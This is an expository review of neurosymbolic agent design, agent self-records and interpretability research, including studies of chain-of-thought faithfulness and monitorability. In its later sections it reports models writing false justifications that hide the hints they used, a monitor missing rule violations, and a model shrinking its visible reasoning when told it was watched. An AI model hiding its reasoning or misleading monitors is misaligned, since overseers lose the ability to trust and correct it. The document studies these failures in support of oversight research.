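*Agentic System with Modal Logic for Autonomous Diagnostics* (Sulc and Hellert, 2025) uses a fixed list of symbols to diagnose faults in a simulated particle accelerator. When a reading looks wrong, the system prompts a language model, which must choose the responsible part from a list that includes cooling, power, vacuum and the klystron, an amplifier that supplies radio-frequency power. If the model chooses cooling, a few lines of ordinary code add the statement `cooling_fault_reported`. A reasoning program then checks the proposed diagnosis against rules written by experts, and another program confirms that the parts involved are physically connected.

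With a fixed list, the rules can use every answer, and an engineer can read the translation code. But the translation loses detail. For example, "the valve is stuck" and "the pump has stopped" both become `cooling_fault_reported`.

The system correctly diagnosed all three test faults, but this is weak evidence for the design. Sulc and Hellert did not compare it with a version that lacked the list or the rules. The language model proposed the right cause each time, so the rules never had to reject a wrong one. The third test included an unrelated vacuum fault as a distraction, but the researchers made it too small for the vacuum monitor to report, so the reasoning program never had to deal with it.

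Another problem is that one of the rules would not catch the error it is meant to catch. It requires a power fault whenever there is a klystron fault. Sulc and Hellert expect it to reject a diagnosis that reverses cause and effect, in which the power fault damages the klystron. But if the system has reported both faults, the rule is satisfied whichever came first. Another rule is meant to state that a cooling fault and a klystron fault can't be the same event. As written, it forbids the system from believing in both at once, so the system could not represent a day when both happened.

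The list causes a different problem when the fault isn't on it. Suppose a temperature sensor breaks and sends a false high reading. If the list has no entry for sensors, the language model still has to choose an entry, and it may well choose cooling. The reasoning program would then receive a valid symbol with no sign that anything was wrong. Similarly, if a deer stands in front of the car, neither `pedestrian` nor `red_light` is true, so the rule lets the car go. The vision network's inner units might respond strongly to the deer, but the interface has no symbol for it.

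With an open vocabulary, the network could report "a deer is standing in the road". But the car's rule doesn't mention deer, and a program that compares names would treat "deer ahead" and "animal in the lane" as unrelated. Another language model would have to decide whether the sentence means "stop", and the car's behaviour would then depend more on that model's judgement than on the written rule. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) raises a similar objection to plans in ordinary language, which are hard to verify without more neural processing.

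Some designers let a pretrained model propose the concepts and link them to a network's internal representations. This saves people from labelling examples, but Marra and colleagues warn that the system may inherit the pretrained model's errors.

A reasonable compromise is a fixed list with an `unknown` option and a free-text note for a human operator. The car could slow down for any unknown object, and engineers could add `animal` to the list if the notes often mentioned deer. This would work only if the network used `unknown` when it should, but neural networks are often overconfident about unfamiliar inputs. Sulc and Hellert tested neither an unlisted fault nor an open vocabulary, so the case for this compromise rests on reasoning rather than experiment.

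### How much uncertainty to pass on

The simplest interface passes only true or false, which discards the network's confidence. The network can instead pass a separate probability for each concept, but the symbolic part then needs a correct rule for combining them. Suppose the network gives `pedestrian` a probability of 0.7 and `red_light` a probability of 0.2. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one hazard is 0.7 + 0.2 − 0.14 = 0.76. If they are related, it could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9.

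A joint distribution avoids this ambiguity by giving a probability for each combination of concepts. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters with pairs of handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1. The training labels indicate only whether the two digits differ. A network can therefore get every label right while classifying every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, which is a reasoning shortcut.

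Suppose the label indicates that the digits differ. They could be 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, and nothing in the training data favours either pair. A well-calibrated network would give each pair a probability of 0.5. The table shows what each kind of interface can express.

| What crosses the interface | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | Chance that the digits differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One definite reading | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
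| A separate probability of 0.5 for each digit | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| A joint distribution | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Separate probabilities cannot express this uncertainty without also making the label uncertain. Let p be the probability that the first digit is 1, and q the probability that the second is 1. If the two are independent, the chance that they differ is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

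This equals 1 only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0. A network trained to get the labels right must therefore settle on one reading, and chance determines which. In 20 training runs, all the networks learned the labels, but 11 swapped the digits.

A joint distribution is not enough, because training can still push the network towards one reading. Van Krieken and colleagues also tested a training loss that spreads probability evenly over all the readings that fit the label. They used the digit task and a second task without shortcuts, in which the label records whether both digits are 1. A positive label means that both digits are 1, so the network can learn what a 1 looks like and then work out the 0s.

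The table shows average results. Calibration error is the typical gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right, so lower is better. The "sequential" network predicts the second digit given the first, while the "four-way" network assigns one probability to each combination of digits.

| Network and training loss | Calibration error, task with a shortcut | Calibration error, task without one | Digits read correctly, task without one |
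|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, ordinary loss | 55% | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| Sequential, ordinary loss | 55% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Sequential, even-spreading loss | 10% | 15% | 89% |
| Four-way, even-spreading loss | 7% | 0.8% | 76% |

With the ordinary loss, the sequential network was as overconfident as the independent one on the task with a shortcut. The new loss greatly reduced this overconfidence, but on the other task it lowered the share of digits the sequential network read correctly from 99.9% to 89%. On that same task, the four-way network read only 69% of digits correctly with the ordinary loss and did slightly better with the new one. A designer therefore needs to know whether the task has shortcuts before choosing a loss. For small rule sets, a program can count the shortcuts in advance.

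This distinction also helps explain a disagreement about the independence assumption. In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) proved that common training losses push independent networks towards overconfidence. Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) replied in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* that the bias comes from applying the methods improperly. According to van Krieken and colleagues, Faronius and Dos Martires tested the problem without shortcuts, where independence does little harm.

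Assuming independence is also harmless when only one concept is in doubt. Suppose the car has been trained on both the ordinary and the emergency rule, as described earlier. When a pedestrian is in view, the labels still don't determine whether there is also a red light. Separate probabilities of 1 for `pedestrian` and 0.5 for `red_light` express this exactly. But under the ordinary rule alone, "stop" fits a pedestrian, a red light, or both, and no two separate probabilities can allow for all three combinations without also allowing for neither.

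The main advantage of assuming independence is that it requires less computation. For 21 concepts, the network has to output only 21 probabilities, while an unrestricted joint distribution needs about two million. Networks can represent dependencies with fewer numbers than that, but reasoning with them may still be slow. Marra and colleagues describe algorithms that calculate upper and lower limits on a probability and narrow them over time. If the car has to brake whenever the chance of a hazard exceeds 10%, it can brake as soon as the lower limit passes 10%, without finishing the calculation.

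Samadi and Schuppert (2026), in *From Hybrid Mechanistic—Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI*, propose two measurements for this kind of interface. The structural violation rate is the share of probability assigned to combinations that break the rules. Belief dispersion measures how widely the probability is spread. In the two-digit example, separate probabilities of 0.5 have a violation rate of 0.5 and the joint distribution has a rate of zero, but both have the same dispersion. In a case study with noisy labels, models with higher scores on both measures had more variable accuracy on new data, so high scores can be a warning. Low scores are less informative, because a network that has confidently swapped the digits scores zero on both.

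### Which way corrections flow

In the simplest design, the symbolic part takes the network's output as given. Agiollo and Omicini reviewed 98 papers that add machine learning to BDI agents or similar designs, and found that few use a much more complex design. The table shows how many papers use a learned component for each job.

| Job in the agent | Papers |
|---|---|
| Planning | 62 |
| Representing beliefs | 46 |
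| Sensing | 8 |
| Revising beliefs | 7 |
| Filtering possible intentions | 3 |
| Generating options | 0 |

The figure for representing goals is unclear, since the text mentions six papers but the accompanying table lists 15.

Of the 46 papers on representing beliefs, 36 describe agents that store them as vectors or ordinary text, split about equally between the two. Only four use knowledge graphs or formal logic. So in most of these agents, a symbolic rule could not check the beliefs without another translation.

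#### Rejecting a report

Belief revision lets the symbolic part reject the network's output. If the car's network classifies the same traffic light as both red and green, the program could keep the car still until the next frame. In most of the seven papers on belief revision, the agent only turns sensor readings into beliefs and does not resolve such conflicts. In one of them, a decision tree suggests an action by adding a belief, and the agent decides whether to follow it or rely on knowledge from human experts.

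The evidence is better for rejecting actions than for rejecting beliefs. In experiments by Kamath and colleagues, for example, a solver blocked forbidden tool calls. It is also easier to define when an action should be blocked, because the program can compare the action with a written policy. To reject a false belief, the program needs either a contradiction or another source of information.

#### Asking for another look

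The symbolic part can also request more information. In some of the papers that Agiollo and Omicini review, a BDI agent can move its camera when its view is incomplete. They suggest extending this so that an agent's beliefs determine what it watches most closely. A car might check the road surface occasionally but watch a child near the kerb continuously.

In *Adaptive Modular Agent Architecture for Hybrid Two-Level Reasoning*, Gnatyshak, Álvarez-Napagao and colleagues built software in which a slower symbolic planner sets goals for a fast neural component, which can request observations from the sensors. They found the software efficient enough in standard simulated environments. They had not yet finished the main test of a complete agent with both components, so we don't yet know whether this arrangement leads to better decisions.

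#### Retraining the network

Rules can also supply new training targets. In EM-NeSy, a method Marra and colleagues describe, the symbolic part updates the network's probabilities given the correct label. In the earlier training example, with probabilities of 0.2 for `pedestrian` and 0.9 for `red_light`, the cases that fit the label "stop" had a total probability of 0.92, so the new targets are 0.2/0.92 ≈ 0.22 for `pedestrian` and 0.9/0.92 ≈ 0.98 for `red_light`. The symbolic program can be of almost any kind, because training adjusts only the network.

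Like the semantic loss, these targets mostly reinforce the network's existing predictions, even when they are wrong. Marra and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a network classifies three images of digits and the only requirement is that the first two digits add up to the third. The network can satisfy this by classifying every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

A person can break this circle by looking at the image and correcting the concept itself. If the image showed a pedestrian and no traffic light, an engineer could change `red_light` to `pedestrian` and add the image to the training set. People can only do this if they understand the concepts, which favours a short, well-defined vocabulary. Mättas and colleagues recommend recording what changed, why, and how the system behaved before and after on the same tests.

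Most of the agents in Agiollo and Omicini's review cannot learn from such corrections while in use, since only 25 of the 98 papers describe agents that update their learned component as they run. Another 43 describe agents that rely on a foundation model to handle new situations without further training, which Agiollo and Omicini consider too optimistic.

### Testing the interface

Training with rules, blocking forbidden actions and passing on joint uncertainty have all shown measured benefits on some tasks. The case for a fixed vocabulary, or for letting the symbolic part direct the sensors, still rests mainly on argument. Mättas and colleagues propose three tests that engineers could run on every new version of a system:

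- Remove one component at each interface and measure what changes.
- Keep an old copy of the knowledge base while the inputs change, to see how much outdated knowledge matters.
- Supply inputs that the system should reject or refer to a person, and check that it does.

They also recommend logging each message that crosses an interface and what the receiving program did with it. For the car, the first test could block the `pedestrian` message and leave everything else connected. If the car still brakes for people on an otherwise empty road with no traffic lights, information about them must be reaching the brakes by another route, and the belief table does not fully explain how the car drives.

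## Do an agent's written records about itself govern what it does?

Many agents keep readable records about themselves as well as the world. These records are part of an agent's self-model, which is whatever it uses to represent its own state, abilities, goals or likely behaviour. A BDI agent may hold a belief about its own goals. An agent built on a language model may fill in fixed fields such as `goal` and `confidence`, keep a short self-description in ordinary language, or write out its reasoning before it acts.

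People can read such records without examining the network, but reading them is not always enough to predict what the agent will do. Suppose the earlier line `goal = "reach the station"` is in the files of a language model that drives a taxi. An inspector can use the line to predict where the taxi will go only if the model produced it from its real state and acts on it.

### Gauges and settings

Some devices in a car have only one of these links. The fuel level moves the fuel gauge, but pushing the needle to "full" adds no fuel. Changing the cruise-control setting changes the car's speed, but the setting doesn't measure that speed, and the car may go faster than the setting on a steep downhill road.

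In a traditional BDI agent, the table of intentions has both links, because the program that runs the agent reads this table to choose the next step. If an engineer deletes `stop` from the table, the car won't brake. A belief about the agent's own goals is a separate entry, such as `my_goal(reach_station)`, and a programmer has to connect it to the goal itself. If a plan adds the belief once and nothing updates it, the belief can remain after the goal is gone. If the program copies the goal into the belief at every step, the belief is accurate, but editing it doesn't change the goal, and the next copy overwrites the edit.

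*Probabilistic Extension of Neuro-Symbolic AGI Robots based on Belnap's Many-sorted Intensional FOL* (Majkić, 2026) describes a stronger connection, which comes from programming languages that let a program hold data about itself. A change to either the program or the data changes the other. The paper proposes a logic in which a robot could store statements such as `Know(I, See(I, blue))`, where "I" names the program that coordinates all the others. The proposal assumes that each pattern in the robot's neural part maps to the right statement, but reasoning shortcuts show that training may not ensure this.

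For the taxi's `goal` line, both links need evidence.

### Keeping the record accurate

A designer can strengthen the first link by not letting the language model write its own record. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes a versioned self-model with eleven parts, including identity, goals, abilities, uncertainty and history. The agent would consult it before acting, and only evidence with a known source could change it afterwards. Outside programs would write the authoritative entries, for example by taking estimates of ability from test results and the list of available tools from a registry. The language model could interpret and summarise these entries but not overwrite them.

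This should make it harder for an agent to overstate its success rate. But no outside program can look up the goal a network is actually pursuing. In Yang's design, each agent has a signed goal contract, so the record would show the goal somebody assigned. The record of the agent's permissions would be more reliable, because a separate program would refuse forbidden actions. An entry such as "may not make payments" would then predict the agent's behaviour even if the language model never read it.

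Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a system that would record each change in an agent's beliefs, the evidence for it and how reliable the source was. A filter would limit or reject changes that have weak evidence but show strong signs of manipulation. In one example, a seller controls several agents that bid in an online auction, and a buyer concludes from the bids that the item is valuable. A good filter would check whether the bids came from independent buyers before accepting that belief.

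Both designs are proposals that deal mainly with the first link, and Yang reports no implementation. Li and colleagues define beliefs as commitments that the system allows to influence later actions, which does not guarantee that the agent will act on them.

### Connecting the record to the agent's actions

Two designs that researchers have tested give the record a clearer role in what the agent does next. Xiaoyang Liu (2026), in *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture*, describes an agent that is always in one of a few named states, such as calm, alert, impulsive or pessimistic. A table P gives the probability of moving from each state to each of the others. After each action, a language model writes a reflection on whether the agent followed its usual tendencies. The model then turns this text into a table of changes, Δ, and the program updates P:

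P_new = Normalize(P + ηΔ)

Here η, which is 0.05 in Liu's code, sets the size of the change, and normalising makes each row add up to 1. Suppose all four states are equally likely to follow "alert". If the reflection is that the agent should calm down instead of acting on impulse, Δ might be +1 for calm and −1 for impulsive. The row then changes from (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) to (0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.25).

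Editing P is certain to change how often each state comes up, because ordinary code draws the next state from it. In Liu's code, this draw is random and does not depend on what the agent has just observed. P sets how often the states occur rather than measuring a tendency the language model already had. The code only puts the state's name into a prompt, and the language model determines what the agent does, so whether "calm" leads to calm behaviour still depends on the model.

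Liu compared these agents with others that wrote reflections but never changed their table, P. In simulations without a language model, agents that started out identical developed distinct, stable personalities only if their reflections changed the table. This result is partly built into the design, because agents with the same table will keep it if nothing can change it. In Liu's experiments with the language model DeepSeek-Chat, agents with different tables described themselves differently. In discussions among five such agents, the group settled on one central member and one outsider, which never happened when the agents were identical. So the tables made a difference, but these results don't show that each agent behaved as its own table described.

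*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tests an agent that searches the web to answer questions about future events. As it searches, the agent fills in fields for a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. At each step, the language model reads the whole history and writes its updated beliefs and next action in a single reply, so the action can depend on anything in the history, whether or not it is in the fields. Murphy writes that the fields constrain "the form of the update rather than its semantics", meaning that the agent has to state a probability but doesn't have to act on it. These beliefs are about the event rather than the agent, but a `goal` field could have the same weakness.

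In one run, an agent forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The recorded probability was 0.65 from the second step to the ninth, and then the agent submitted 0.28. According to Murphy, the drop came from the model combining two existing concerns about the site's static maps, not from a new search result. The lower forecast was better, since the answer turned out to be no, but anyone reading the record one step earlier would have expected a much higher one.

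### Editing the record

An experimenter can test the second link directly by editing the record, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. Let r be the record and h everything else the agent has access to. Write A(h, r) for what the agent does and G(h, r) for what it should do if it follows the record. After changing r to r′, the experimenter checks whether

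A(h, r′) = G(h, r′)

and repeats this for many edits. This is the same idea as an interchange intervention, except that the experimenter changes readable text instead of activations. For the taxi, the results might look like this:

| Change | What the taxi does | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| `goal` becomes "reach the airport" | Drives to the airport | It acts on the record |
| `goal` becomes "reach the airport" | Drives to the station | It ignores the record, or has the destination from somewhere else |
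| `goal` becomes "arrive at the station" | Drives somewhere else | It reacts to the wording and not the meaning |
| The passenger's message now asks for the airport, but `goal` stays the same | Drives to the airport | It gets its destination from the message |

The second result is hard to interpret because the passenger's original request may still be in the taxi's context, and a sensible agent might notice the conflict and correct the record. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to remove every other copy of the destination. Even if the taxi always follows an edited `goal`, it may have other goals that the record omits, such as earning higher fares by choosing longer routes.

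Murphy ran a simpler experiment that removed the belief fields. Without them, the agent scored about 70 on about 400 forecasting questions, on an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50. Adding the fields raised the score by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 with Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-5.4 the score fell by 0.4, which could be chance. Keeping the record helped two of the three models, but not necessarily because they acted on its contents. Murphy suggests it may have helped them write better search queries.

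Another of Murphy's experiments suggests how a designer could strengthen the second link. The program deletes older history, so the model sees only its instructions, its latest record, its latest action and the result of that action. Older evidence can then affect the forecast only through the record. On 92 questions, this version scored 75.1, against 72.7 with the full history. The difference could be chance, but deleting the history showed no sign of harming the forecasts. A designer could do the same for the taxi by deleting the passenger's message once the `goal` line exists, though a mistake in that line would then be harder to correct.

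The link between an agent's records and its behavior is strongest when ordinary code reads the records. In one of Murphy's setups, if the agent ran out of steps, the program submitted the recorded probability as the forecast. Changing a recorded 0.65 to 0.20 at that point would have changed the forecast to 0.20, whatever the language model had concluded.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Most current language models can write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. An experimenter can edit this record too. Suppose a model adding 27 and 64 writes "7 + 4 = 11, so carry the 1", and the experimenter deletes the carry and lets the model continue. An answer of 81 would show that the model relied on the written step. If it still answered 91, that would mean it noticed the change or worked out the sum another way.

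Some of the best-known figures on written reasoning come from an experiment that tested the first link by changing the question instead. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes the experiment, which Anthropic published in April 2025. The researchers added hints to test questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers and left out the hint.

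An inspector who read only the reasoning would therefore have missed the influence of most hints. But the models may still have acted on what they wrote. Exame reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. For example, a hint that the answer is B might lead a model to start from a premise that favours B and reason from it to B. Editing the premise would change the answer, so the written reasoning would govern the behaviour even though it didn't mention the hint.

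These two models are now old, and the hint test covers only one kind of influence. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, proposed a wider set of tests, in which a second AI model, the monitor, reads the reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses six of them, and gives the monitor the reasoning and information about the task, but not the final answer. In some tests, the monitor has to detect an outside influence, such as a hint or an instruction to answer wrongly on purpose. In others, it has to identify which theorems the model applied, or predict whether the model will admit that it lacks information or claim to have finished the task anyway. These tests measure how much a reader can learn from the reasoning, and none of them involves editing it.

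According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading an agent's reasoning can be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than watching its actions and outputs alone. But the reasoning can also mislead the monitor. Exame describes a British government test in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra breaking rules in a security simulation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's published account doesn't give the number of records or explain why the monitor did worse with the reasoning, so this result may not be typical. The monitor might have accepted a plausible justification in the reasoning, or the two related models might share blind spots.

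### What makes written reasoning informative

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and others, measures two abilities that affect how much a reader can learn from a model's written reasoning. The first is how well the model solves problems without writing any reasoning. A model that doesn't need written steps may not act on the ones it writes. The second, called controllability, is how well the model can follow instructions about what its reasoning should look like. If it can change its reasoning at will, it may write something that does not reflect its real state.

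The study found that models solve more problems without written reasoning when their basic training makes them better at predicting text. Some changes to the network's design have the same effect. Controllability can increase with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and with training on text that other models wrote. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models that are better at predicting text are also better at working without written reasoning. Since developers use all these methods to make models more capable, OpenAI expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

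Controllability has risen quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI described the low scores of models at the time as good news for monitoring. Later tests used more than 13,000 tasks. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives these results for reasoning of roughly 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words):

| Model | How often it changed its reasoning as instructed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
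| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

When researchers told GPT-6 Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less of it. In some successful simulated attacks it wrote only commands to its tools, which left no written reasoning to inspect or edit.

However, a model that can control its reasoning when asked may not do so on its own. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared controllability with monitoring results across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the instructions the models had to follow and the monitoring test used.

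Training can also make reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its reasoning R carries more information about its own output Y. The standard measure is

I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

where H(Y) is a reader's uncertainty about the output beforehand and H(Y | R) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning. Suppose safe and unsafe outputs are equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning lets a reader predict the output with 90% accuracy, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has supplied about 0.53 bits.

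Bakker, Anwar and their co-authors tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors after training to shorten it, training against a monitor, or training on artificial documents. Monitoring improved in all three cases. The method also made it easier to predict unsafe responses from the reasoning of ordinary models. It doesn't use a monitor during training, so it avoids directly rewarding models for fooling one.

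This is encouraging evidence that developers can make written reasoning more useful to a reader, but the formula does not distinguish reasoning that causes an output from reasoning that only predicts it. If a model selected an answer before writing anything and then reported it accurately, the written reasoning would be highly informative. But the model might still give the original answer if an experimenter edited that report.

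## Can a self-model held in a network's activations be read?

A network might represent its own goals or abilities in its activations without writing anything down. Suppose the taxi's network misreads some road signs at night, and an inspector wants to know whether it represents its own unreliability. If it does, a program should be able to predict from the activations when the network is about to misread a sign. The network also has to use this information, so if an experimenter changes the relevant activations, the taxi should slow down or ask for help more often.

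Even then, the pattern might only register how dark the image is, which would also predict mistakes and could make the taxi slow down. A self-model has to contain information about the network, not just about its input. To check, engineers could train the network on night scenes until it makes fewer mistakes, then show it the old images again. The pattern should change if it measures reliability, but would stay the same if it measures only darkness.

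### Building a self-model in

In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) gave small agents a separate self-monitoring module. Each agent moved around a simple grid, saw one of two cues through visual noise, and went to one of two places to show which cue it had seen. On half the trials it also had to output its confidence.

The module received 89 numbers, including the agent's memory and how strongly the agent favoured each action. It was trained to predict whether the agent's next decision would be correct. Phua then replaced the module's output with zeros and changed nothing else. The table gives averages for 20 separately trained agents.

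| | Module working | Module removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| How well confidence separated right decisions from wrong ones (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The design guaranteed that removing the module would destroy the confidence signal and spare the decisions, because the confidence output read only from the module and the action output bypassed it. The module's compression of its inputs is more informative. It reduced 89 inputs to about two independent quantities, which predicted errors better than a standard statistical summary of the same size, so it had evidently learned to keep information that helps predict errors. But errors depend heavily on the noise in the cue, which is a property of the input, so the experiment does not show how much of the confidence signal reflected the agent's own weaknesses.

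In another of Phua's experiments, agents with the module tolerated much more noise in their memory than agents without it. They kept this advantage when Phua switched the module off and let the actions bypass it, so the advantage doesn't show that the agents were using a self-model.

Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, had a system learn about itself by disabling its own parts. The main tests used an artificial network with 24 components, whose roles Tomaszewski had fixed and hidden from the learning program. Some components formed redundant pairs, in which either member could do the job alone. If C is the size of the change in the network's output, the program can recognise such a pair from

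J = C(both disabled) − C(first disabled) − C(second disabled)

For example, if disabling either component alone changes the output by 0.01 but disabling both changes it by 0.20, J is 0.18. The program disabled each component once, then a limited number of pairs. Its average error in predicting the effects of untried pairs fell from 0.0335 after 4 pairs to 0.0148 after 56. In a separate test, shuffling which result belonged to which pair raised the error from 0.0138 to 0.0740, so the predictions depended on how this particular network was organised.

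The system could also act on its predictions. It had to disable one of six pairs of components while doing as little damage as possible. Choices were scored from 0 for the best available to 1 for the worst. Choosing at random scored 0.38, and following the predictions scored 0.26. However, this was not significantly better than adding up the effects of disabling each component alone. The program was also poor at recognising components that work only in combination.

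This self-model is about the network, but it is a separate statistical model fitted to the results of the experiments and is not contained in the network's activations. The study therefore shows that a system can acquire useful knowledge of its own structure, but not that ordinary training produces such knowledge inside a network.

### Asking the model

An inspector can ask a language model about its internal state, but the model has read countless descriptions of minds and can give a plausible answer without consulting that state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around this by planting a known concept in the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and checking whether they reported it:

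1. Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about dust", and subtracted the average for other words. The difference is a vector that represents dust.
2. The prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
3. Lindsey added the dust vector to the activations at one layer while the model answered.
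4. A second model graded the answer. To pass, the answer had to be coherent, report an injected thought and name the right concept. It also had to report the thought before mentioning the word, since otherwise the model might have worked out the concept by reading its own output.

Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. A positive report was therefore strong evidence of an injection, but a denial was only weak evidence against one. If half of all trials contained an injection and the model denied detecting anything whenever it failed, there would still be a 44% chance after a denial that the researcher had injected something. In one trial where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and then remarked that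 the ocean was calm.

Several controls make these reports more convincing. Injecting concepts did not make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions, so it was not simply becoming more agreeable. The model also still passed 18% of the time when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so the result did not depend on it claiming to detect a thought just to talk about the concept. But the explanation in the prompt mattered a great deal. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the concept.

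A related experiment tested whether models use their earlier states to judge what they intended. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added a vector representing "bread" to the activations that came before the word, the model accepted it as intentional. The text was identical in both cases, so the answer depended on the model's activations. The result also means that altering those activations can make a model claim an intention it never formed.

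A planted concept is much simpler than a self-model, and Lindsey warns that the mechanism behind these reports may be shallow. For example, one part of the network might detect any unusually strong pattern, which would explain the "yes", and the pattern's ordinary influence on the next words might then explain why the model names the right concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) could help separate these steps because it tells the model that half the trials are controls and grades detecting a thought separately from naming it. The models in Lindsey's study are also old now. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best among them, so newer models may do better.

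An inspector would usually care more about a lasting tendency than a planted word. Engineers could train the taxi's model to choose long routes, using examples that never describe the habit, and then ask it how it chooses. Jan Betley and others studied this kind of self-description in 2025. Lindsey says earlier work shows that models have some ability to identify tendencies they learned in training, but notes that most of it did not examine activations. A model could describe its habit correctly by using knowledge about itself that is separate from the habit, much as a BDI agent's belief about a goal is separate from the goal.

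### Training a decoder to answer questions

A model may also conceal what it knows, so researchers have trained decoders that read its activations directly. In LatentQA, a method by Alexander Pan and others, the decoder is a language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the decoder's training data as sets of activations, questions and answers. For instance, a researcher tells the model being studied to talk like a pirate and records its activations during a conversation. The decoder then learns to answer "How does the assistant speak?" from those activations. The researcher knows the right answer from the instruction.

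Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider range of tasks, with about a million examples. Some were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement was true. In others, the decoder had to predict the words before or after a passage from the activations for the passage alone. To insert an activation vector v, the researchers put a placeholder in the decoder's prompt and changed the placeholder's own activations h to

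h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

This scales v to the same length as h, so that vectors from different sources have a similar influence.

They tested these decoders on secrets that other researchers had trained into models. In one test, 20 models played a version of Taboo, each giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The decoder had not been trained on activations from models like these, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another test, where the secret was a hidden instruction, it scored 59% against 52%. On one of the three kinds of secret, however, a method that used only the model's text did better than reading activations.

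Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained similar decoders on simpler data. They found that rewording a question could change the score by 10 percentage points and that the decoders produced fabricated answers in very confident language. One decoder, asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, produced a fictitious story about a memorable brand name. Decoders can also leave out concepts that are present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines decoders that stop reporting particular concepts after further training.

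Correct answers can also mislead, because of a problem called text inversion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that a decoder may reconstruct nearby text from the activations and then answer from that text. For example, if a passenger has asked for the station, a decoder could report that the taxi's goal is to reach the station, whatever goal the network is pursuing.

### Descriptions that rebuild the activations

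A natural language autoencoder needs no questions or known answers. It consists of two language models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train together. The first turns a vector of activations h into a short description in English, and the second turns the description back into a vector ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making

‖h − ĥ‖²

small. The researchers report the share of the variation in the activations that the second model recovers:

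1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation vector, so always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The decoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require the description to be true, or even readable. To get readable English, the researchers first train both models on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They then penalize the first model for moving far from that starting style, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes. Without the summaries, some early runs produced garbled text while their reconstructions kept improving.

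People can check a decoder's claims about the text the model was reading. For a decoder trained on Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the general theme were right, but only 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details were. Claims that recurred over several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. An inspector needs claims about the model's thoughts, but nobody can check those in the same way.

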